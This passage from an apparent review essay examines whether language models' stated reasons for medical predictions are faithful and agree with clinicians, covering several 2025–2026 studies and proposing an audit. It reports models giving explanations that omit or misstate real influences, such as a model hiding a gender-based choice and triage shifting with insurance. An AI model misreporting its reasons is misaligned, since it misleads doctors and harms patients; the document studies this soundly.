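Case reports are a large source of clinicians' reasons that doesn't require a panel. In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn published reports into 14,489 diagnostic questions, each with a list of the clinician's reasons. They measured what share of those reasons appeared in a model's written reasoning on 897 test cases. DeepSeek R1 scored highest of the models they could test, at 64.2%. QwQ-32B scored 59.0% and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 32.4%.

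Many of these reasons are arguments rather than features. One report describes a man who developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body. His doctors diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out three other causes. One was his transplant drug, which they excluded because its level had not risen before the psychosis began and the psychosis continued after the level fell. A top-five list could include "drug level" but not this argument. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned one of the doctors' three reasons and attributed the psychosis to the transplant.

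The 64.2% is probably too high because Wu and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times and scored the reasoning from a correct attempt if there was one. DeepSeek R1 was right in 32% of single attempts and at least once in ten attempts for 48% of cases. A doctor who asked it once would therefore often get reasoning that led to a wrong diagnosis.

The measure also doesn't penalize extra reasons. Wu and colleagues left out precision because a case report may not include every valid reason. That is sensible, but it means a model can score better just by writing more. Models that wrote longer reasoning did have higher recall, with a correlation of 0.79.

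The researchers could not score OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model, because its full reasoning was hidden from users. For such models, clinicians' reasons can be compared only with the explanation shown to users.

Training on clinicians' reasons raised the diagnostic accuracy of both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by about 14 percentage points over ten attempts, but recall of those reasons rose by 16 points for Qwen and only 3 for Llama. As with the hospital notes, diagnosing correctly and giving the doctor's reasons are partly separate skills.

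*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found a closer link. It scored ten models' diagnoses and reasoning against an expert panel's, giving 3,033 pairs of scores, and the two scores in a pair never differed by three points or more. This suggests that these models seldom combined a good diagnosis with reasoning that the experts would reject. The paper's conclusion that the result rules out superficial pattern-matching goes too far, because a model that recognised the disease from a superficial pattern could still write the textbook reasons for it.

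### A validated risk score for preeclampsia

In the preeclampsia study, the reference is a published risk model that doctors use in early pregnancy. Cristofor and colleagues started with an invented low-risk pregnancy and changed one factor at a time, producing 129 cases. Eight language models estimated the risk for each case, and the researchers calculated how strongly each of 22 predictors affected the estimates. They then did the same for the published model.

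| Model | Shared predictors in top eight | Matching directions, of 22 | Rank correlation | Match in size of effect (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 7 | 18 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 19 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Gemini | 5 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Copilot | 4 | 17 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Meta | 4 | 17 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Mistral | 4 | 11 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Grok | 3 | 17 | 0.49 | −0.37 |

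After correction for chance, sharing seven of the top eight predictors gives an overlap of 0.80, sharing five gives 0.41, and sharing three gives almost 0. The models therefore range from close agreement to no more agreement than chance. Mistral's 11 matching directions are also what random guessing would produce.

Claude and GPT-5 matched the reference much better on the direction and order of effects than on their size. R², which measures the match in size, would be 1 if the effects were identical and 0 if the match were no better than giving every predictor the reference's average effect. On order, Meta's model had a rank correlation of 0.67, but its R² was close to zero. A model like this could correctly treat high blood pressure as more important than age and still raise its risk estimate far too little when blood pressure is high. Cristofor and colleagues found that several models had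 smaller effects than the reference, and suggest this may be because the models avoid extreme probabilities.

Blood pressure was the strongest predictor in the published model, with twice the effect of the next strongest, but Gemini gave it almost no weight. Copilot reversed the effects of two blood markers, so results that should have raised the risk lowered it.

These results are less certain than the table suggests. Each model was given each case only once, so we don't know how much its estimates would have varied if the same case had been repeated. For weak predictors, even the direction of the effect could be due to chance. All the effects are also changes from one low-risk pregnancy, and a model might weigh the same factors differently in a woman who already had several of them.

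Some of the cases may also have been impossible. Every description included the time since the last pregnancy, so if the researchers changed only the number of previous births, one case would include that time for a woman who had never given birth.

Cristofor and colleagues compared measured importance with a validated score and did not ask the models which predictors mattered. Claude's close match therefore shows that its estimates responded to roughly the right predictors, but not that Claude would have named them. The researchers also warn that a difference from the published model does not prove a clinical mistake, because that model is a well-tested reference that may itself be wrong.

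### Models trained on patient outcomes

In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, the records of 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain, each with 18 variables. The model estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital, then ranked the variables by importance and gave each a weight from 1 to 10. The study compared this stated importance with the SHAP importance of the variables in an XGBoost model trained on the outcomes of 1,016 other patients.

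The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.37 with a plain prompt and 0.32 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Adding examples of patients who had died gave 0.47, and combining the examples with step-by-step reasoning gave 0.35. With only 18 variables, these estimates are all imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the plain prompt runs from −0.1 to 0.7, so the study can't show which prompt gave the best match. The researchers also asked for each ranking only once.

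The motor score, which records how well a patient moves in response to commands or pain, was near the bottom of XGBoost's ranking but near the top of GPT-5.3's. Neurologists would expect it to matter. However, the record also contained scores for eye opening and speech, and the muscle power of all four limbs. XGBoost may have obtained most of the same information from those variables, so that the motor score added little, just as a model can do without creatinine if it has urine output.

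The two models also predicted almost equally well despite their different rankings. GPT-5.3 had a ROC-AUC of 0.874 with the plain prompt, and XGBoost had 0.913. Evidently, more than one way of weighing these variables can work.

Dasula and colleagues compared a much weaker model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with XGBoost on 300 hospital admissions. Both had to predict acute kidney injury, and Qwen also had to name the five most important features. Some versions of the prompt included XGBoost's top five features for that patient, with their importance and direction, and some included four worked examples.

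| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | F1 score | Jaccard index with XGBoost | Same top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's record only | 49.0% | 0.000 | 0.145 | 2.3% |
| Record and XGBoost's features | 52.0% | 0.133 | 0.658 | 37.7% |
| Record and four examples | 68.3% | 0.596 | 0.204 | 1.0% |
| Record, features and examples | 75.3% | 0.722 | 0.741 | 82.0% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall for the patients who had kidney injury. Qwen's score of zero means that it correctly identified none of them, although they made up about half of the sample. Together with its accuracy of 49% and ROC-AUC of 0.500, this suggests that it answered "no kidney injury" for almost every patient.

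If Qwen gave every patient the same label, no feature can explain a difference between patients' labels. Qwen still named five features for each patient, each with a direction. On average, XGBoost's list shared a little over one of these five features, but even a perfect match would only have given reasons for an answer that never changed. The Jaccard index of 0.145 is better than the 0.06 that random lists from 50 features would average. The researchers' disagreement score of 1.54, on a scale where 2 is complete opposition, is also slightly better than chance, because their method penalises features missing from a list and so gives random lists a high score too.

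When the prompt included XGBoost's features, Qwen listed about four of the five, but its accuracy rose by only three percentage points. Dasula and colleagues seem right to call this "shallow adoption", meaning that Qwen repeated the features without using them much. The four worked examples raised accuracy by 19 points but barely increased the list's overlap with XGBoost's. In Qwen, at least, the stated features and the predictions could change almost independently.

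The last row needs more caution. XGBoost's features came with the direction of their effect, so if a patient's top five all raised the risk, XGBoost had probably predicted kidney injury. Qwen may have learned from the examples to infer XGBoost's prediction and follow it. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but note that Qwen remained less accurate than XGBoost.

### Choosing features for another model, or explaining its predictions

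In the opioid study by Ding and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only chose diagnosis codes, and the researchers trained a separate model on them to make the predictions. On a measure of accuracy suited to rare outcomes, the model scored 0.191 with 500 codes chosen by Claude, 0.291 with 500 chosen by the best statistical method, and 0.458 with all 1,908 codes. A simple method that favours codes recurring more often in patients with the disorder also scored 0.191.

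Part of this gap may come from the instructions, which made Claude's task somewhat different from that of the statistical methods. Claude was told to leave out any diagnosis that was a consequence of existing addiction, to prefer broad medical concepts, and not to rely purely on how common a code was. The statistical methods ranked the codes from the data and could use whatever predicted the outcome.

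Language models may be more useful for improving lists of possible causes that algorithms have found in patient data than for replacing them. In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models on seven intensive care outcomes and found that trained models nearly always predicted better, but they report that the language models were good at editing such lists.

In the 14 intensive care cases described earlier, Llama 3.2 rarely named the features that had contributed most to the XGBoost predictions it was explaining. One likely cause is that the two models received slightly different information. Zhu and colleagues removed implausible values from Llama's records but not from XGBoost's inputs. Lactate, one of XGBoost's most influential features overall, was missing from 81.5% of the test records. XGBoost may have learned something from the absence of the test, while Llama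 had no lactate value to cite.

### Why a mismatch with a trained model is neither unfaithfulness nor medical error

Suppose a hospital trains its own model on past patients, and that model's five most important features for the invented patient are age, urine output, lactate, respiratory rate and white cell count. The language model's stated list includes three of these, plus blood pressure and creatinine, which look like mistakes.

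However, blood pressure did affect the language model's prediction, so its report of blood pressure was correct, and the hospital's model is not evidence against that. The language model's actual error was omitting insurance type. Comparing the two lists would not reveal this error because insurance type is on neither list.

The mismatch also wouldn't show that the language model was medically wrong. The hospital's model may give blood pressure little weight even if low blood pressure is harmful, because doctors treat it with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A very sick patient can then have a normal reading, which makes vasopressor use a better sign of danger than blood pressure. Vasopressor use was among the most important variables in the XGBoost model for bleeding in the brain.

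A trained model's list can also change with its training data. When Ding and colleagues resampled theirs, the lists of codes that mattered most to LightGBM, one of their trained models, overlapped with an average Jaccard index of about 0.77. A language model's list can't be expected to match a trained model's list more closely than those lists match each other.

A mismatch is still a reason to investigate. If the language model also predicts worse than the trained model, as it did for brain haemorrhage and kidney injury, poor weights are one possible explanation. To test this, researchers could find patients for whom the two models disagree, check whether the feature they weight differently accounts for the disagreement, and see which prediction was closer to the actual outcome. For instance, a language model that gave too much weight to the motor score should overestimate the risk for patients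 whose motor score is poor but whose other signs are good.

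## Why agreement with clinicians does not show faithfulness

A mismatch with a medical reference does not show that a model misreported its reasons, and a match does not show that it reported them correctly. For the invented patient, changing the model's list can raise its overlap with the clinicians' list while lowering the number of listed features that affected the prediction:

| List | Shared with the clinicians | Effect of at least 0.05 |
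|---|---|---|
| The model's list | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| The same list with urine output instead of age | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| The five features with the largest effects | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Replacing age with urine output would make the model's stated features match the clinicians' choices perfectly, but it would also remove a true statement about the prediction. Training the model to agree with clinicians would reward that change.

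This can happen even when the clinicians are right. The overlap would be the same if the 0.60 had been chosen at random.

### Sorting the features

An auditor can sort each feature by whether the model stated it, whether the model used it to make its prediction and whether the clinicians chose it. A feature counts as used if removing it changes the predicted risk by at least 0.05.

| Feature | Stated | Used | Chosen |
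|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, blood pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Respiratory rate | Yes | No (0.03) | Yes |
| Creatinine | Yes | Only when removed with urine output | Yes |
| Urine output | No | Only when removed with creatinine | Yes |
| Age | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insurance type | No | Yes | No |
| Temperature, white cell count, heart rate | No | No | No |

Age lowers the model's overlap score, although the model reported it correctly. The auditor should ask the clinicians whether age ought to affect the prediction. Five of the ten chose age, so the clinicians would probably accept its influence. If they objected, the developer would need to change the prediction, because removing age from the list would only hide its effect.

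An auditor should remove creatinine and urine output together before calling the claim about creatinine false. For the invented patient, that test shows the model used information about the kidneys. If removing the pair had no effect, the claim would be false even if every clinician agreed with it. A reader with medical knowledge could easily miss such an error because they would have no reason to doubt the claim. Respiratory rate has a small effect that could be partly chance, so its test needs more repeats.

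Urine output is on the clinicians' list but not the model's. The auditor could find patients with normal creatinine and very little urine, and check whether the prediction responds to the urine measurement. If it does, the model left a feature it used off its list. If it doesn't, the list was right to omit urine output, but the prediction may be missing an important warning sign.

A model can also mention something that neither affects its answer nor interests clinicians. Purkayastha and colleagues warn that, after learning a patient's background, a model may add assumptions about lifestyle or pain perception to its explanation without changing its answer. An auditor should record these statements too, because they can influence how a doctor sees the patient.

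### Influences on neither list

Insurance type affected the invented patient's prediction but is on neither list.

*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) reports real influences of this kind. Seven models, most of them small, recommended one of five invented family doctors whose ratings, fees and names varied at random. A woman's name raised a doctor's chance of being recommended by 2.5 percentage points. Names suggesting that the doctor was Hispanic, South Asian or Black raised it by 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with White-sounding names. The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of their stated reasons.

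Gillani and Baig conclude that only tests of behaviour would reveal these effects. That seems right, but the omissions were not necessarily misleading. Each reason was only one or two sentences long, and raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the chance of a recommendation by 31.4 points, so a short, accurate reason would mention the rating and leave out the name. Small effects can still matter when a model makes thousands of recommendations.

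*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives a clearer example of a misleading omission. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. But such concealment was not the usual pattern. In predictions of people's income, changes in education and occupation were more likely than other changes to make an explanation highly misleading, but changes in race, sex or age were not.

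Removing insurance type also doesn't show whether the model responded to the patient's particular insurance or to any mention of insurance. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, had models rate the urgency of 352 children's emergency visits on a five-level scale. They added one line about each child's circumstances at a time, and the prompt told the models not to base ratings on insurance. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratings changed as follows:

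| Line added | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% |

The model gave identical answers in five runs on the same test set, so random variation does not explain these changes. But opposite facts about insurance had similar effects, so the model seems to have responded largely to the mention of insurance. The differences between the two rows, about four percentage points in each direction, are better evidence about the effect of insurance status itself. For the invented patient, the auditor should substitute each of the other insurance types and compare the predictions.

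The wider evidence on insurance is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* cites an audit of emergency triage in which homelessness and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but insurance did not.

Other details about a patient's social position can have large effects. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026), a GPT-5 model chose which of two patients should receive a scarce service. The prompt described the patients as identical in need, prognosis and expected benefit. A high-status job lowered a patient's chance of selection by 19.5 percentage points compared with hourly service work. These effects are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use, because the model had to choose between patients with no medical difference. Gandhi and Balas asked for a choice and priority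 scores but no reasons, so the study can't show whether the model would have reported the influence.

If insurance type still affects the prediction after these checks, the hospital has to decide whether it should. The simplest remedy is to leave it out of the record, as long as someone checks that another field, such as an address, doesn't take its place.

### Perfect weights and inconsistent classifications

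A model can correctly state all the weights in a clinical score without applying them. *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* (Heston and Hwang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the revised Geneva score, which doctors use to estimate the probability of a blood clot in the lungs. The score gives points for age, previous clots, recent surgery or fracture, cancer, heart rate and three other findings. Up to 3 points is low risk, 4 to 10 is intermediate and 11 or more is high. A 72-year-old (1 point) with cancer (2), a previous clot (3) and a heart rate of 104 (5) has 11 points, which is high risk.

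Heston and Hwang listed the score's components without naming the score and asked Claude to give each one a weight. They asked 10 times, then 10 more times in everyday language and a different order. Claude gave the exact published points all 20 times.

Claude then classified every possible patient. The score has seven yes-or-no findings and three heart-rate levels, which gives 2⁷ × 3 = 384 patients. One version of the prompt stated whether each finding was present or absent. The other listed only the findings that were present and said that the rest were absent. Claude classified every patient twice with each version.

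| | Present and absent findings | Present findings only |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the score | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| High-risk patients classified as low risk | 24.2% | 1.4% |
| Same category in both runs | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| Correct total, where Claude named a Geneva score and gave a total | 52.8% | 91.8% |

The low agreement does not by itself prove that Claude ignored the weights it had stated. In nearly all of the disagreements, Claude rated the patient too low. A model that used its stated weights but required more points for each category would also rate many patients too low. Heston and Hwang did not ask Claude where it would set the boundaries between categories.

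Other results are harder to explain this way. Heston and Hwang compared 12,738 pairs of patients in which one patient had all of the other's findings plus at least one more. Claude put the patient with more risk factors in a lower category in 2.3% to 3.3% of pairs, depending on the run. No set of positive weights can produce such a reversal, wherever the category boundaries are. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since about a quarter of patients changed category between identical runs.

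Patients with equal totals provide stronger evidence, because they should always be in the same category if the weights and boundaries are fixed. The study compared 3,114 pairs of patients who had the same total but different numbers of absent findings. According to the published counts, Claude put them in different categories in 45% to 57% of pairs. That is about twice the rate at which a single patient's category changed between runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The patient with more absent findings usually got the lower category, which suggests that Claude gave some weight to the number of absent findings.

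When Claude showed its reasoning, it named a Geneva score 91% of the time, although the prompt never mentioned one. This would have looked reassuring, and a doctor who recognised the score might not have checked the arithmetic. With the longer wording, nearly half of the totals were wrong.

The study does not directly test faithfulness. Heston and Hwang asked Claude to weight the components in general, not to report what it had used for a patient, and Claude may have remembered the published table. They also asked for a one-word classification, which left no room to calculate the total, though Claude often ignored this instruction. It might have done better if it had been allowed to work out the total. Even so, the perfect match between Claude's weights and a clinical reference was little help in predicting how it would classify patients.

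Turning this into a test of faithfulness would take little work. The 384 patients include every combination of findings, so each patient with cancer, for example, has an otherwise identical counterpart without it. The existing classifications therefore already show the effect of removing each finding. The researchers would only need to ask Claude, after each classification, which findings had mattered for that patient.

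### Edits that look more human

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) measured faithfulness and agreement with people on the same answers, though not in medicine. Ten Llama and Qwen models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then made a small edit meant to reverse its own answer and classified the edited text.

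The researchers counted an edit as faithful if the model's answer changed. To measure agreement with people, they calculated the share of edits that fell on words human annotators had marked as evidence:

edits on marked words ÷ all edits

Larger models did better on both measures. The rank correlation with model size was 0.87 for faithfulness and 0.78 for agreement. On film reviews, for example, the smallest Llama model reversed its answer 4% of the time and the largest 89%. The share of edits on marked words rose from 0.33 to 0.50. So across models of very different ability, explanations that look more human can also be more faithful.

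The choice of prompt did not have the same effect on both measures. In one version, the model first listed the words responsible for its answer and could then edit only those words. In another, it made the edit in the same conversation as its original answer. The table gives averages calculated from the published results:

| Prompt | Faithfulness, all models | Agreement, all models | Faithfulness, three largest Qwen models | Agreement, three largest Qwen models |
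|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Same conversation | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Reasons listed first | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that listing reasons first makes the edits more human-like but less faithful. This is true of the three largest Qwen models, whose faithfulness fell on both tasks. Across all ten models, faithfulness was about the same as with a plain request, though somewhat lower than in the same-conversation version. The safer conclusion is that a prompt can increase agreement with people without increasing faithfulness, and sometimes makes the model less faithful.

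The larger models may also have scored lower on faithfulness because a model that can change only the words it has listed has fewer ways to reverse its answer. A failed edit might therefore involve the right words but not change them enough. Even so, anyone who judged the prompts only by agreement with people would have chosen the one that made the strongest Qwen models less faithful.

### When agreement is useful evidence

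Clinicians name lactate because it helps predict death. A model that predicts death well must get similar information from its inputs, so a claim from the model that lactate mattered is more likely to be true than a claim that an irrelevant feature did. Agreement can therefore raise our confidence in an accurate model's stated reasons when the model and clinicians rely on the same evidence.

Agreement with clinicians can raise our confidence in a model's stated features, but how much depends on the features and how we test them. When features are removed one at a time, two of the five the clinicians chose for the invented patient influence the prediction, and so do two of the five they didn't choose, so their list doesn't help identify what the model used. If both kidney features count as used, the model used four of the five chosen features and two of the five others, which makes the clinicians'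 list quite informative.

This argument works only if the model predicts well, and it supports claims about the model's general pattern better than claims about one patient. It also fails if the reference was available to the model, as in the kidney injury study, where Qwen mostly copied the features in its prompt.

Agreement also matters for safety. If the model correctly reported that insurance type had raised the patient's predicted risk by 0.08, the explanation would be faithful, but doctors would still have good reason to reject the prediction. The best way to find out whether a model relies on medically sensible evidence is to compare the clinicians' list with the measured effects, not just with the stated reasons.

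Overlap scores can understate a safety problem because they treat every missing feature alike. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes a study of five difficult cases written by clinicians, in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those most important for safety. The review recommends scoring rules that prevent good marks on minor items from making up for a dangerous omission. A panel could apply the same idea to feature lists by marking the features that every explanation for a particular patient should include.

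### A joint audit

Measuring faithfulness and agreement on the same patients shows how the two are related. The study by Afolabi and colleagues can't show this, because its physicians rated replies to different questions from those used to test faithfulness.

A hospital could audit a model on 200 patients with ten fields each as follows:

1. **Fix the plan.** Write down the model version, prompt and settings that the hospital will use, along with the length of the lists, the groups of related features and the smallest effect that counts. The settings deserve care. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management*, the proportion of responses that gave the reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings.

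2. **Collect predictions and reasons.** Run each unchanged record five times, and ask for the five most important features after each prediction. This produces 1,000 predictions and 1,000 lists. If doctors will see explanations in prose, split them into separate claims and check each one, an approach that *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) uses.

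3. **Collect the clinicians' lists.** Give clinicians the same text and the same menu of features, without showing them the model's list. They should choose features, not judge whether an explanation is faithful, a question on which the specialists in the study by Yeo and colleagues agreed no better than chance. With 12 clinicians and three for each patient, each clinician would make 50 lists.

4. **Remove each field.** Run each altered record five times. Including the unchanged records, this takes 200 × (10 + 1) × 5 = 11,000 predictions.

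5. **Test groups and controls.** Removing the kidney features together takes another 1,000 predictions, as does each alternative insurance type. Also add a finding that should clearly raise the risk. When Aljohani and colleagues added to each record that the child was having a seizure, a version of Qwen that they had trained for triage raised the urgency every time. Without a control like this, a model that ignored every change to the record could appear free of bias.

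6. **Allow for chance.** If single predictions have a standard deviation of 0.03, an effect measured with five runs of each version has a standard error of about 0.019. Even if no feature mattered, about 90 of the 2,000 measured effects would exceed two standard errors, and about 17 would exceed 0.05. Run the surprising and borderline cases again before drawing conclusions about individual patients. If the model gives yes-or-no answers, Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a paired test that takes account of the direction of each change.

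7. **Sort the features.** For every patient, record which features the model stated, which the prediction used and which the clinicians chose. Review the features that were used but not stated, and those that were stated but had no effect.

8. **Report the results separately.** Give the two faithfulness shares, for false claims and omissions, and then the chance-corrected overlap beside the clinicians' agreement with one another, each with an interval from resampling patients.

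Averaging faithfulness and agreement into one score would hide whether a model's predictions or its explanations need fixing. A model that scored 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.1 for agreement would have the same average as one with the scores reversed. The first model's explanations would correctly show that it relied on features doctors had not chosen, so the hospital should investigate its predictions. The second model's explanations would look sensible but misstate which features drove its predictions, so the hospital should not show them to doctors as the reasons for those predictions.

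The same data can also show whether a stated feature is more likely to have affected the prediction if clinicians chose it too. For the invented patient, two of the four stated features that the clinicians chose had an effect of at least 0.05, and so did age, the one they did not choose. One list from each of the 200 patients would provide 1,000 stated features, enough to properly compare those the clinicians chose with those they did not.
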